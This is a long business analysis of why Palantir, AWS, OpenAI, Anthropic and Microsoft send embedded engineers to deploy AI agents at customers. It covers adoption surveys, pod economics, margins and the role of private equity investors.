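Palantir's revenue reached $2.313 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than in all of 2023, and 49% of it was net profit. But the company has been slow to earn back its early losses. Its net profits for 2023, 2024 and 2025 total $2.3 billion, well short of the $3.96 billion deficit of mid-2020. The deficit also grew after that. Palantir made an operating loss of $1.2 billion in 2020, largely because the listing triggered the release of shares promised to staff. With profits of more than $1 billion a quarter, it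 should close the remaining gap quickly.

### Government demand and the AI boom

Embedded engineers can explain much of this history. They found out what the product should be and helped existing customers find new uses for it. Palantir told investors in 2020 that its growth depended partly on this work. The growth of the Expand customers fits that account. The timing fits less well, because the practice dates from the 2000s and the large profits came only in the 2020s.

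Government demand was another cause. In the first half of 2020, as the pandemic spread, Palantir's government revenue rose by 76% and its commercial revenue by 27%. Government customers supplied $112 million of the $159 million increase, nearly all of it from existing customers. Earlier work by Palantir's engineers may well have helped it win this business, but the pandemic was a separate cause. Palantir also benefited from suing the US Army in 2016. It won, and it credits the victory with changing how the whole federal government buys software. Governments still supplied 54% of its revenue in 2025.

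The AI boom probably contributed more to Palantir's recent growth. Revenue grew by 29% in 2024, 56% in 2025 and 96% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. Sales to American companies grew fastest, rising by 148% in that last period and overtaking sales to the US government for the first time. Businesses wanted help with AI in those years, and Palantir had a product, AIP, ready for them. Its years in the field deserve some credit, since AIP relies on the ontology. Without the boom, Palantir would presumably have grown more slowly with the same engineers, as it did before 2024.

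Palantir's growth by region also suggests that the forward-deployed model was not the main cause. Customers outside the United States provided 60% of Palantir's revenue in 2019. According to 金融界's *Palantir(PLTR.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a Chinese report on the third-quarter call, American customers provided 84% in the latest quarter, after their spending had risen by 119% in a year. These figures imply that revenue from the rest of the world rose by only a little over 25%. Palantir sells the same platforms abroad, so the difference would probably be smaller if the model were the main cause. Palantir may have sent more of its engineers to American customers, but strong American demand for AI and defence software is a simpler explanation.

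Palantir's share price is even weaker evidence. The shares held by outside investors were worth about $13 billion at the listing and $299 billion in June 2025, or 67 times the company's revenue for that year. A price that high depends mostly on what investors expect of AI. On the day Palantir announced that its revenue had grown 96%, its shares rose 1.5% and then fell as investors sold other AI stocks, according to *Palantir's revenue rises 96% to $2.3 billion* (Gerut, 2026).

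People study Palantir because it survived, which also makes it hard to draw any lessons from the company. A vendor that sent engineers to its customers in 2008 and ran out of money in 2013 would have left no S-1 and few favorable memoirs. Palantir survived because investors covered about $4 billion of losses over 17 years, which very few start-ups can expect. Amazon could afford losses on that scale, though AWS would expect its return mainly from selling computing.

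Palantir's customer groups avoid this bias within the company because the figures still include customers who dropped out. A similar test of the model would count the failures among all the vendors that adopted it in, say, 2010. Without such a comparison, Palantir's accounts show that the model can make money and roughly how long one company had to wait for a profit, but not the odds for the next company that tries it.

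## Why did AI and cloud providers turn to embedded engineers?

Palantir first sent out engineers because its customers could not share their data or explain what they needed. AI and cloud companies faced a different problem. By 2025 any business could use a capable model through an API, and most had tried one, but few had rebuilt much of their work around it. Amazon says it created its new unit because customers have "moved past exploring what AI can do" and want it at the core of their operations, and many have asked for expert engineers to work beside their own. Vasquez said AWS had "a ton of demand" for such help (Bensinger, 2026, *Amazon's AWS commits $1 billion toward new unit for embedded AI engineers*).

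This is probably true, but it explains little. Most companies would welcome skilled engineers from a supplier willing to spend $1 billion on them, even if they had no trouble with AI. It also leaves out what the supplier gets in return.

### The claim that 95% of pilots fail

The best-known evidence that companies struggle with AI is a bad statistic, that 95% of their pilots of generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code) were failing. Estrada (2025) reported it in August 2025 in *MIT report*, a Fortune newsletter. The number came from *The GenAI Divide*, a report by NANDA, a project on AI agents at the MIT Media Lab. Technology shares fell that week, and Fortune (2025) explained a few days later that investors had misread the report as a verdict on AI as a whole.

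NANDA's researchers interviewed representatives of 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences. They asked about AI tools made for a particular task inside a company. Of the organisations, 60% had looked into such tools, 20% had piloted one, and 5% had put one into use with a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit. The researchers concluded that 95% of organisations were getting "zero return".

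Most of that 95% never ran a pilot. Rob Wiblin, of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, points out that if 20% of organisations piloted a tool and 5% succeeded, a quarter of the pilots succeeded. The standard for success was also high. By Wiblin's account, a project had six months to show its effect, so one that broke even or was on course to make money in its second year counted as a failure. Werbach (2025), in *MIT Report on Generative AI Deployments Criticized for Lack of Evidence*, read the report several times, found no support for "zero return" beyond the 5% figure, and called on NANDA to publish its data or retract the report.

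The sample was also far too small. Wiblin thinks the 5% comes from the 52 interviews alone, which would make it two or three companies. If three of ten pilots succeeded, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere between 7% and 65%, even with a random sample.

NANDA also found that projects with an outside partner reached deployment about 67% of the time, compared with about 33% for projects that companies built themselves, BigDATAwire reports. These figures are weaker support for forward-deployed engineers than they appear. Any mix of the two rates gives an overall rate of at least 33%, but only a quarter of pilots succeeded, so "deployment" here presumably means something easier to achieve than a lasting effect on profit. Companies may also hire outsiders for standard problems and keep unusual ones for their own staff, in which case outsiders would succeed more often without being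 more capable. And according to Wiblin, all four of the report's authors were developing or selling agent systems, which the report recommends as the remedy.

The study is therefore close to useless as a measure of how often AI projects fail, and its pilots also ran on models from 2024. It is a little more useful for explaining why the pilots stalled. Respondents most often named their organisation's unwillingness to adopt new tools as the obstacle, yet staff at more than 90% of the companies regularly used AI for their own work.

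### How many companies have agents in production?

Later surveys are larger and cover agents. For *The state of AI in 2026*, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,719 people for the consulting firm McKinsey in May and June. The accounting and advisory firm KPMG (2026) surveys American companies every quarter. Deloitte, another such firm, asked how many AI pilots of any kind had reached production. Genpact, which runs business processes for other companies, published its results in November, as reported in EconoTimes' *Genpact Survey Finds AI Use Far Exceeds Financial Tracking* (2026).

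| Survey | What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Genpact, in EconoTimes | Agents in production | 79% |
| Genpact, in EconoTimes | Agents in broad and consistent use across functions | 20% |
| KPMG | Building, testing or deploying agents | 62% |
| KPMG | Systems of several agents already deployed | 25% |
| Tinkoff and colleagues | Scaling agents, at companies with revenue of $1 billion or more | 40% |
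| Tinkoff and colleagues | Scaling agents, at smaller companies | 22% |
| Deloitte | At least 40% of AI pilots moved into production | 25% |

The shares range from 20% to 79%, and Genpact found both extremes in one survey. Most of the spread comes from differences in the questions asked. A company with a single agent that resets passwords can truthfully report an agent in production. The word "deployment" is also ambiguous. KPMG's *AI Investment and Agent Deployment Hold Steady Amid Growing Focus on Pragmatism* (2026) put agent deployment above 50% in June, but KPMG's next release gives 53% for that quarter and explicitly includes companies still building and testing.

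By 2026 most large companies could probably get an agent into production somewhere, but they had much more trouble deploying agents widely. In McKinsey's survey, no more than about 12% of respondents were scaling agents in any single business function, such as IT or marketing.

The effect on profits is smaller still. Only 37% of McKinsey's respondents credited AI with any contribution to their company's operating profit, about the same as a year earlier, even though the share of large companies scaling agents had risen from 27% to 40%. Yet 80% said AI had made them personally more productive. These results are self-reported, and McKinsey, KPMG, Deloitte and Genpact all sell help with adopting AI, so they have little reason to play the problem down. Still, the pattern matches NANDA's finding about individual use and comes from a much better sample.

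Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) offer a general explanation in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but at a pace "bottlenecked by the speed of human and organizational change" more than by what the models can do. Their example is medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years, so patients gain little until somebody finds a faster way to test drugs. In a company, an agent might draft a contract in a minute and then wait two weeks for the legal department to approve it.

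If they are right, a better model will not close the gap on its own, and a vendor that wants its models used has to help with the slow part. McKinsey's flat profit figures are consistent with this, since models improved a great deal over that year. But an ordinary delay would explain the figures just as well, because companies that began scaling agents in the spring would hardly see the effect in their profits by June.

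However, engineers can speed up only some of this. Six programmers can connect the contract system to the approval system within weeks, but they can't make the head of the legal department trust the result or agree to a smaller staff. Palantir gave that side of the work to its Echoes. McKinsey's survey suggests that it matters, since the 6% of respondents who reported the largest gains tended to come from companies that had redesigned whole workflows around AI instead of adding it to existing ones.

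Some customers would also rather do the work themselves. Nearly a third of McKinsey's respondents said their organisation had decided against buying at least one piece of software because it could build the same thing with AI coding tools. Van der Veken, a senior partner at the firm, says many executives used to assume that AI was beyond their own technology teams and that they needed an outside partner to move fast, but that this is changing. Companies evidently need somebody to fit AI to their business, but that alone doesn't explain why that person should work for AWS or OpenAI.

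### The parts a model can't supply

Some of the difficulty is technical. An agent that pays invoices has to use records from several systems, as the airline's warranty agent did, and it needs permission to send money.

Suppose a building-supplies company wants such an agent. Its written policy is to reject any invoice that lacks an order number. The clerk who has handled invoices for eleven years knows that one timber supplier always leaves the number out, and she looks it up herself because the company can't do without the timber. Nobody has written this down. An agent that follows the policy will reject the invoice, and a few weeks later the supplier will stop delivering timber.

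An engineer can find this exception by running the agent on 200 old invoices and comparing its decisions with the clerk's. Suppose they disagree on 14. The engineer and the clerk go through these together. In some, the agent misread a figure, which the engineer can fix. In a couple, the clerk made the mistake. The rest depend on rules that only the clerk knows, and the engineer adds them to the agent's instructions. The clerk would probably not have thought to mention the timber supplier if someone had simply asked her for the rules. All 200 invoices, with the right answers, become the evaluation that the agent must pass again after each change to the model or the instructions.

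The engineer also has to work out the agent's permissions. The agent may need to read a supplier's bank details to make a payment, but it should not be able to change them, because fraudsters often send fake invoices with new account numbers. The company's security staff have to approve each permission.

Tasks with many steps leave less room for error. If an agent takes ten steps and gets each one right 95% of the time, it gets all ten right only about 60% of the time, assuming the errors are independent and it never catches one. At 99% a step, it gets all ten right about 90% of the time. Current models do better than this because they catch many of their own errors, but an agent has no way to notice that it has broken a rule nobody told it about.

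Companies seem to have become warier of relying on automated tests alone. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports on a survey by the technology news site VentureBeat of organisations that use autonomous agents. In August 2026, 56% either already let agents make some changes to live systems based on automated evaluations, without human review, or were preparing to within a year, down from 75% in July. Part of the drop may come from a different set of respondents, since opinions seldom move that far in a month.

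In an essay, a16z argues that for complex problems in a particular industry, the tools, tests, connectors and instructions around a model matter more than the model's raw capability. Engineers often call these things the model's harness, while a16z calls them "scaffolding". The firm sees the new services companies from OpenAI and Anthropic as an admission that a general-purpose AI worker cannot handle every problem. The argument has some merit, but a16z has an interest in it because it invests in start-ups that sell specialised AI products.

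Customers need engineers for the technical work, and the vendor's engineers have some advantage because they know how the model tends to fail and can ask colleagues to change the product. But a good programmer employed by the building-supplies company could talk to the same clerk. AI is also taking over parts of the job. Amazon has its own agents assist at every stage of a deployment and claims that this cuts the time from months to days. Agents can quickly write connectors and match fields between databases, but it is less clear that they can get the clerk to recall details such as the timber supplier.

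### Trading margin for a moat

The case for vendors sending their own engineers to customers is largely commercial, and a16z published an early version of it in June 2025, a year before the AWS announcement. Schmidt (2025) wrote *Trading Margin for Moat* for founders of AI start-ups. Investors had spent a decade telling such founders to build products that customers could adopt by themselves with a credit card, as they do with Slack or Dropbox. Schmidt told them to send people to set the product up instead. "Enterprises buying AI are like your grandma getting an iPhone," Schmidt wrote, because they want to use it but need someone to get it working.

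Schmidt's evidence is the history of three companies that sell business software over the internet. Salesforce keeps records of sales, Workday of employees, and ServiceNow of requests to the IT department. All three needed a lot of fitting at each customer, and it was expensive. Salesforce reportedly burned more than $52 million to earn $22 million in revenue before outside partners took over much of the work. But once a company had moved its records and habits into one of these systems, it rarely left. That is the moat in the title. From the customer's side it is lock-in. The vendors could then raise prices and leave installation to others, and their gross margins rose, much as Palantir's did:

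| | Gross margin at listing | Gross margin in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| ServiceNow | 63.2% | 79% |
| Workday | 54.1% | 75% |

The usual objection, which sceptics also made to Palantir, is that services don't scale. A low margin may also mean that the product isn't worth much without the labour. Critics also say that vendors should leave such work to partners. Schmidt replies that start-ups should care about total gross profit, not gross margin. A company with $10 million of revenue and an 80% margin makes $8 million in gross profit. If on-site engineers help it reach $20 million of revenue at a 55% margin, it makes $11 million. Schmidt also thinks a vendor has to learn how to do the work before it can teach partners.

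The arithmetic is sound as long as the engineers cause the extra sales. The historical evidence is weaker because Schmidt picked three of the most successful software companies of their generation, which raises the same problem as drawing lessons from Palantir. These examples leave out companies that spent heavily on installation and never saw their margins rise, and there must have been some. Schmidt's better point may be that AI now makes installation cheaper, so the low-margin years could be shorter this time.

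Schmidt also argues that OpenAI and Anthropic began embedding engineers because the leading models had become "more interchangeable", so they needed another reason for customers to choose them and stay. A company may be able to switch models by changing a few lines of code. But once a supplier's engineers have spent two months building an agent around one model and testing it on the clerk's invoices, switching means rerunning all the tests and fixing whatever breaks. When Schmidt's essay came out, 22 of the 311 jobs on OpenAI's careers page were for forward-deployed or solutions engineers.

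This fits AWS less well. AWS rents out models from several developers, so it matters less to AWS which one a customer picks. It competes with other clouds, above all Microsoft's and Google's, and wants customers' agents to run on its own computers. Its engineers install a semantic layer, a governed map of what the customer's data means, in the customer's own AWS account for the agents to use. The customer's staff can then run everything without AWS's engineers, while the customer keeps paying AWS for the computing. Amazon does not say that it created the unit to sell more computing. It does promise that "when customers succeed, we succeed", and because AWS charges by use, it earns more when successful customers use more computing.

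### What a pod has to earn

A rough calculation shows how much extra use AWS would need. It rests on these assumptions:

- A pod has six engineers, each costing AWS $400,000 a year in pay, shares, travel and overheads.
- They spend 45 calendar days with one customer and go straight on to the next.
- The customer pays no fee.
- AWS earns its average operating margin on whatever extra computing the customer buys. Peers, in *Amazon's Cloud Surge Wins Over Wall Street*, gives that margin as 39.4% for the second quarter of 2026.

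Six engineers cost $2.4 million a year, so 45 days of their time costs about $296,000. To earn that back at a margin of 39.4%, AWS has to sell the customer about $751,000 of computing that it would not otherwise have sold. Spread over three years, that is about $21,000 a month.

The invoice agent alone would probably not use that much computing. A large company might use that much if it built a dozen more agents, or moved its order records to AWS so that the agents could reach them. This may be one reason for AWS to teach the customer's staff to build their own agents.

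The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Net cost of the pod | Margin on extra sales | Extra sales needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $296,000 | 39.4% | $751,000 |
| Engineers are with customers only 70% of the time | $423,000 | 39.4% | $1.07m |
| Customer pays a fee of $150,000 | $146,000 | 39.4% | $370,000 |
| Lower margin | $296,000 | 20% | $1.48m |
| Higher margin | $296,000 | 60% | $493,000 |

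AWS intends to charge for its engineers' work. Constellation Research reports that AWS will set fixed prices based on outcomes instead of billing by the hour. AWS has not said how much of the engineers' cost those prices will cover.

The margin is the hardest assumption to judge, because AWS's average margin across everything it sells can differ a lot from its margin on one more sale. If the new agent runs on servers that would otherwise stand idle, the extra sale costs AWS little more than electricity, and the margin could be well above 39.4%. If AWS has to buy new AI chips, which are expensive and soon out of date, the margin could be much lower. It falls further if AWS gives the customer a discount, or if the agent uses another company's model, since the developer takes a share of the price. Some customers would also have moved the same work to AWS without the pod. If half the new spending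 would have come anyway, the customer has to spend twice as much before the pod pays for itself.

The calculation also omits what the engineers learn. Schmidt advises vendors to connect field staff directly to the product team, since field staff are closest to the customer. Amazon says many of its forward-deployed engineers also build AWS's AI services, which would give them that direct connection. AWS could turn some of what its pods build into products, as Palantir did with Foundry. Nobody can estimate the value of this learning in advance, and a vendor can easily use it to excuse projects that lose money.

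### $1 billion next to Amazon's other spending

The $1 billion AWS announced is large for a services business but small for Amazon. AWS's sales were running at about $184 billion a year in 2026, so the sum is roughly two days of AWS revenue. Amazon is funding the unit entirely from its own balance sheet (The Next Web, 2026), whereas OpenAI and Anthropic brought in outside investors for theirs.

If AWS spent the whole $1 billion on engineers and charged customers nothing for them, it would need about $2.5 billion of extra sales to recover the money at its average margin. At the 37% growth rate that Peers reports for the second quarter, AWS's revenue rises by about $50 billion a year. The unit would have to generate about a twentieth of one year's increase, and it could take several years to do so. In practice, the $1 billion also covers credits, which cost Amazon less than their face value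 because customers redeem them for Amazon's own computing.

In October, Fortune put Amazon's planned capital spending for 2026 at about $220 billion. That is more than AWS's annual revenue, although part of it goes on warehouses and other things unrelated to AI. Data centres cost nearly as much idle as in use, so a company that builds this many needs customers to use them. By this reasoning, the $1 billion is a kind of marketing for the $220 billion investment. If it raised the annual return on that investment by half a percentage point, it would pay for itself in about a year.

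This motive is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Amazon has not given it as a reason, and AWS was not short of customers when it launched the unit. In the quarter that ended that day, AWS grew more than twice as fast as a year earlier, and its operating margin rose. Amazon may be concerned about later years, since the data centres it is building now will need customers long after the current surge in demand. It may also want a broader mix of customers. A few AI developers such as OpenAI have reserved enormous amounts of computing, and AWS would be safer if thousands of ordinary companies also ran agents on its machines.

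Amazon can afford for its embedded engineering unit to fail, since losing the whole $1 billion would cost about five days of operating profit. Palantir's early losses came to several times its annual revenue and could have ended the company, so its spending on embedded engineers is stronger evidence that it believed in them.

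## How do OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft organise the same work?

Microsoft, like Amazon, is funding its unit alone. OpenAI and Anthropic each set up a separate company, funded mostly by private equity firms, which buy whole businesses, try to make them more profitable and then sell them. The engineers do much the same work in all these units. Ownership has less effect on that work than on who loses money when it goes badly and which customers the engineers reach first.

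### OpenAI's own team and the Deployment Company

OpenAI employed forward-deployed engineers directly before it created a company for them. The team, under Colin Jarvis, divided a project into scoping, validation and delivery. For the building-supplies company's invoice agent, scoping would mean sitting with the clerk and deciding which part of her work the agent should take over. In validation, the engineers would build an evaluation from old invoices and check that a model could pass it. They would write the system that pays real suppliers only after a model had passed. This order saves money because the team has not yet built much if it discovers during validation that the agent can't do the job.

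In May 2026 OpenAI added the OpenAI Deployment Company, or DeployCo. OpenAI majority-owns and controls DeployCo but made it a standalone business so that it could develop its own pace and way of working. The in-house team continues, and customers may work with either group or both.

A typical DeployCo project begins with a diagnostic, a study of where AI would be most valuable to the customer. The customer's managers and DeployCo then pick a few workflows, and engineers embedded with the customer design, build, test and launch systems for them. These phases resemble the in-house team's, with a first step familiar from management consulting.

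The investors put $4 billion into DeployCo, valuing it at $10 billion before the investment and $14 billion after it, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches AI consulting arm valued at $14 billion* (2026). Press reports use both valuations. Ordinary shares at that price would have given the investors about 29% of the company, but they negotiated unusual terms that limit both their losses and their gains.

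The American private equity firm TPG leads the group of 19 partners. Three of the others, Bain & Company, Capgemini and McKinsey, already sell the kind of help that DeployCo will sell. Axios's generous interpretation is that the three will learn early what OpenAI's models will be able to do and share this with their clients. Its cynical one is that OpenAI persuaded them to "help fund their own disintermediation", meaning their removal as go-betweens. Both may be right, because a consultancy that expects to lose work to DeployCo anyway is better off owning part of it.

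DeployCo has been recruiting engineers by buying the firms that employ them. Its first staff were to be the 150 or so people at Tomoro, which has built AI systems for the supermarket chain Tesco, the airline Virgin Atlantic and the games company Supercell. In July DeployCo agreed to buy Northslope, another applied AI firm, whose founders came from Palantir. Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope* reported that this would bring DeployCo to "hundreds" of forward-deployed engineers, but did not give the price.

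Both deals needed regulators' approval when OpenAI announced them, and it is unclear whether either has closed. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches OpenAI Deployment Company, acquires Tomoro* treated the first purchase as complete in May, but OpenAI said at the time only that it had agreed to the deal and expected to close it "in the coming months".

As a separate company full of newly acquired teams, DeployCo could have trouble passing what it learns back to OpenAI. Palantir rotated its engineers between customers' sites and the core product. OpenAI promises that DeployCo will stay closely connected to its researchers and product teams, so DeployCo's engineers can build for future models. OpenAI did not explain in its launch statement how this will work, and staff who joined through Tomoro have no former colleagues at OpenAI to contact.

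### Anthropic's engineers and Ode

Anthropic divides the work roughly by customer size. Systems integrators such as Accenture and Deloitte lead most projects at the world's largest companies. Anthropic's own engineers work directly with some large customers. The services company it formed in May with Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman and Goldman Sachs serves mid-sized businesses, such as community banks, regional health systems and manufacturers. Anthropic says these businesses lack the staff to do this work themselves.

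Anthropic's *Manager of Forward Deployed Engineering* (2026), a job advertisement from April, describes an in-house team that builds agents inside Fortune 500 companies. It offered a manager in London £255,000 to £325,000 a year. Anthropic's advertisement for the engineers lists the job under sales, but the duties include building and shipping applications with the customer's staff. The job therefore doesn't seem to match Ray Wang's suspicions about salespeople with an engineer's title.

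Few community banks could afford to hire such people, so the new company is supposed to give them a share of an engineer's time. Hellman & Friedman (2026) announced the company's name on 15 July as Ode with Anthropic, usually shortened to Ode. Its core is Fractional AI, a small services firm it acquired in May. Fractional's founders, Chris Taylor and Eddie Siegel, run Ode as chief executive and chief technology officer.

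Anthropic's example of a typical project is for a group of medical practices whose clinicians lose hours each day to notes, billing codes and requests for insurers' approval. A small team first meets with the clinicians and IT staff to find out where the time goes. Ode's engineers, with help from Anthropic's Applied AI staff, then build tools that fit how staff already work. Anthropic wrote this in May, before Ode had a name, so the example describes planned work rather than a completed project.

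Ode is small. It had 100 engineers around its launch, according to MarketScale, and a Blackstone executive compared them to "special forces" rather than a large army. By late August it had about 160, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post that relays Wall Street Journal reporting. That month Ode also bought Casper Studios, another AI services firm, which it had already worked with for a shared client.

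Ode's engineers work in pods, each on a single project. Ode tries to hire some pods as existing teams through its "bring your own team" scheme, which invites groups of two to five engineers to apply together. It interviews them on the same day, makes all the offers at once and tries to put the group on the same first project. These engineers should not need weeks to learn to work together, which matters if a project lasts only a few months.

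Ode has far more money than it needs for salaries. *Anthropic takes shot at consulting industry in joint venture* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that investors committed about $1.5 billion. If an engineer costs $400,000 a year, the figure assumed above for an AWS pod, 160 engineers cost $64 million a year, and $1.5 billion would pay them for about 23 years. Ode can use some of the rest to buy other firms. But a shortage of suitable engineers seems to limit it more than capital does. In November, The Information's *Anthropic’s PE-Backed Venture, Ode, Pushes to Get Paid for AI Results* reported that private equity firms and AI developers were still working out how to hire enough of them.

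They were also still working out what to charge. The details come from Le Fil IA's *Ode, la société d'Anthropic soutenue par des fonds de capital-investissement* (2026) and deserve some caution, because AI agents write the French news site's articles. Ode had several dozen clients by November. Most paid a fixed price for the design and launch of a custom tool, and fewer than 10% also paid a performance bonus. Ode wants more of them to pay one.

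One of these clients, LogicGate, sells software for managing risk and compliance. It paid a fixed price of a few million dollars for an agent that helps set up new customers, and setup time fell from 120 days to 90 or less. LogicGate owns the agent outright and has begun selling it to other companies.

To agree on a bonus for this result, both sides would have to agree on what caused it. Some of the 30 days LogicGate saved could have come from hiring two more people or signing up simpler customers that quarter. A fixed price avoids this question, but Ode pays for any overrun and earns nothing extra if the agent is worth ten times its price.

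Ode lets clients keep the software, which makes it look more like a consultancy than like Palantir, whose Devs turned such work into products for all customers. If a competitor of LogicGate asked for a similar agent, Ode might have to write it again, while LogicGate was already selling one. Ode's engineers would still be faster the second time, and Anthropic can use what its own staff learn on these projects to improve Claude. Anthropic may also welcome LogicGate reselling the agent. If the agent runs on Claude, as Ode's systems are meant to, each new buyer brings Anthropic more consumption revenue without further work from an engineer.

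#### The academy

Anthropic took a cheaper approach to the shortage. On 2 October 2026 it announced that it would spend $100 million to train 10,000 "Frontier Deployed Engineers" by the end of 2027 (*Claude Frontier Academy*, 2026). The first groups come from consultancies and integrators such as Accenture, Capgemini and McKinsey, and from customers such as Morgan Stanley and the drug maker Novo Nordisk. They attend a 12-week residency, according to Millward's *Anthropic Invests $100M Into Frontier Deployed Engineer Residency* (2026).

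Anthropic kept the initials FDE, but most of these people will work for the customer or an integrator, whereas forward-deployed engineers usually work for the vendor. The budget comes to $10,000 per person. Their employers pay their salaries, which could easily be twenty or thirty times as much each year. In exchange, Anthropic gives up some control over what they do. For example, an Accenture engineer who has learned to deploy Claude can deploy a rival's model the following month.

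### Microsoft Frontier Company

Despite its name, Microsoft Frontier Company is a division of Microsoft. It has its own president, Rodrigo Kede Lima, and is separately accountable for its finances. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft Launches Its Own Forward Deployed Engineering Unit, the ‘Frontier Company’*, reports from sources that it looks like a makeover of existing Microsoft groups, chiefly the consulting arm and the Cloud Solution Architects programme. Foley could not establish whether the $2.5 billion was new money or came from existing consulting budgets.

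Microsoft's $2.5 billion could quite plausibly come from existing budgets. It works out to about $417,000 for each of the 6,000 people, roughly what one of them might cost for a year. Microsoft's launch statement does not give a spending period, but if it is about a year, the pay of existing staff could account for nearly all of the money. Foley describes the 6,000 as engineers and salespeople, so the number who write code is smaller. Four days after the launch, Microsoft announced about 4,800 job cuts, most of them in its Xbox games business and in commercial sales.

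A reorganisation can still be useful. Microsoft did not have to find 6,000 new people in a market where Ode has trouble finding a few hundred, and its staff have already worked inside much of the Fortune 500, as The Next Web's *Microsoft launches a $2.5 billion AI deployment business with 6,000 engineers* (2026) points out. A consultant who installed a bank's databases five years ago knows which ones are hard to work with. Judson Althoff, who heads Microsoft's commercial business, says the new unit "goes beyond" forward-deployed engineering because it adds industry knowledge and help with managing change, but Palantir's Echoes also did much of this.

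Microsoft gives no standard length or sequence for its projects. Its main example is the London Stock Exchange Group, where its engineers and industry specialists built AI into Workspace, a program for finance professionals. Users can now ask it complex questions and get answers drawn from both databases and documents. The team revised the system repeatedly, using clients' comments and tests with real users.

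One of the division's slogans is "No Pilots. Scale from Day One", but the work at the stock exchange evidently included plenty of testing. Testing matters because so many problems appear only once an agent works with real records. The slogan may therefore be mainly a request for customers to commit before the work starts. Lane Shelton, a colleague of Foley's who advises Microsoft's customers, thinks the business depends on that commitment. In Shelton's view, Microsoft deploys the system free to win the customer, and the "consumption meters are the payback", as when it moved customers to Azure, its cloud. An AWS pod has to earn back its cost the same way.

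Microsoft, like AWS, doesn't need customers to use a particular model, since it offers models from OpenAI, Anthropic, its own laboratory and open-source developers. DeployCo doesn't have that freedom. Constellation Research puts the chance that it would use an Anthropic model, even where that was the better choice, at "nil". Fractional AI's 11-month partnership with OpenAI ended when the company now called Ode acquired Fractional AI. Yet Taylor, now Ode's chief executive, has compared choosing a model to choosing a programming language, as one ingredient in an engineered system, and engineers who share that view would presumably want to choose between models.

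### Whose margins fall, and who bears the losses?

Custom work lowers a software company's margins, as it did Palantir's for many years. A separate company can hide those low margins. Suppose a customer pays $3 million for an agent that takes $2.4 million of engineers' time to build. In the first year, the customer also spends $1 million on the model, which costs its developer $400,000 to supply.

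| Who does the work | Revenue | Cost | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company does both | $4m | $2.8m | 30% |
| The model developer, with engineers elsewhere | $1m | $0.4m | 60% |
| The separate services company | $3m | $2.4m | 20% |

The customer pays the same and the engineers cost the same in both cases, but an investor who looks only at the model developer sees a margin twice as high. OpenAI and Anthropic had reason to avoid being suspected, as Palantir once was, of being consultancies in disguise, because both were preparing to sell shares to the public in August, as Parekh describes.

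The separation probably works better for Anthropic than for OpenAI. A company normally has to include any subsidiary it controls in its own accounts, so DeployCo's payroll should still lower OpenAI's margins. Anthropic was one of three lead partners that each committed around $300 million to Ode, about a fifth of the total. If its stake is similar, it would normally report only its share of Ode's profit or loss, and Ode's revenue and salaries would not affect its margins. Anthropic would still bear the cost of the Applied AI engineers it lends to Ode, unless Ode pays for them.

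OpenAI also seems to have kept most of the risk. Axios reports that DeployCo's investors have a guaranteed minimum return of 17.5% and a cap on their profits, neither of which appears in OpenAI's announcement. The Next Web's *OpenAI closes The Deployment Company* (2026) puts the guarantee at 17.5% a year over five years. If that compounds, the investors' $4 billion has to grow to almost $9 billion. If DeployCo earns less, someone, presumably OpenAI, has to make up the difference.

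These terms make the investment more like an expensive loan than a purchase of shares. If DeployCo does very well, the cap leaves most of the gain to OpenAI, and if it fails, OpenAI still owes the investors a great deal. The investors carry some risk, because they would need the guarantee most if companies stopped spending on AI, which is also when OpenAI would find it hardest to pay.

Reports on Ode mention no such guarantee, so its backers, including Anthropic, probably share any losses as ordinary investors would. Microsoft bears all of its own losses, though $2.5 billion is small for a company of its size.

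### Why private equity firms take part

OpenAI's promise of 17.5% a year suggests that it wanted more than money. Private equity firms can also supply customers, because they "control access to large numbers" of companies at the same time, according to the trade publication Capacity. Palantir often needed six to nine months to win one customer. A private equity firm that owns forty companies can introduce DeployCo to all forty chief executives, and it has some say over whether they keep their jobs. OpenAI says its investment and consulting partners sponsor more than 2,000 businesses.

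The firms want AI in these companies partly because they make much of their money from selling the companies. Suppose a firm owns a manufacturer that makes $20 million in annual profit, and buyers pay 12 times annual profit for such businesses, so the manufacturer is worth $240 million. An agent that saves it $2 million a year adds $24 million to the sale price if the buyer believes the savings will last, so the agent would be worth building even if it cost $3 million. Lichtenberg recalls Fortune's reporting that 85% of buyers consider a company's use of AI in its finance department when they value it.

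Patrick Healy, the chief executive of Hellman & Friedman, was open about this motive. He called the near-term value to the firm's own companies "substantial" in a press release from GIC, the Singaporean sovereign wealth fund that also invested in Ode. Ode will start with its investors' companies, many of them industrial, before expanding more broadly, according to Forrester's *What Anthropic’s Two Recent Announcements Mean For Manufacturers*.

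A private equity firm doesn't need to own part of an AI services company to get this benefit. It could hire Ode or employ its own specialists. PYMNTS's *Private Equity Groups Begin Placing AI Experts in Portfolio Companies* (2026) reports that some firms have begun to place AI experts in the businesses they own. But a stake does bring some extra benefits. DeployCo's private equity investors get seats on its board. OpenAI's offer to them in March also included early access to new models, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI lures private equity firms with guaranteed returns in race against Anthropic*, which cites Reuters. While engineers are scarce, an owner's companies are also likely to get them sooner than other clients.

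The investors also hope to profit from the services themselves. Companies spend about six dollars on services for every dollar they spend on software, according to Lichtenberg, and a firm that does some of this work with AI could take a share of a very large market. DeployCo's investors have less to gain here than Ode's because their profits are capped.

The guarantee of 17.5% a year was meant to attract investors, but it gives them less reason to send DeployCo customers than a return that depended on its sales would, at least until DeployCo does well enough to pay more than the minimum. Their main remaining reason to recommend DeployCo is that its engineers will improve the companies they own. That is better for those companies, since an owner with a large stake in DeployCo's sales might press them to hire it when a rival would do the job better.

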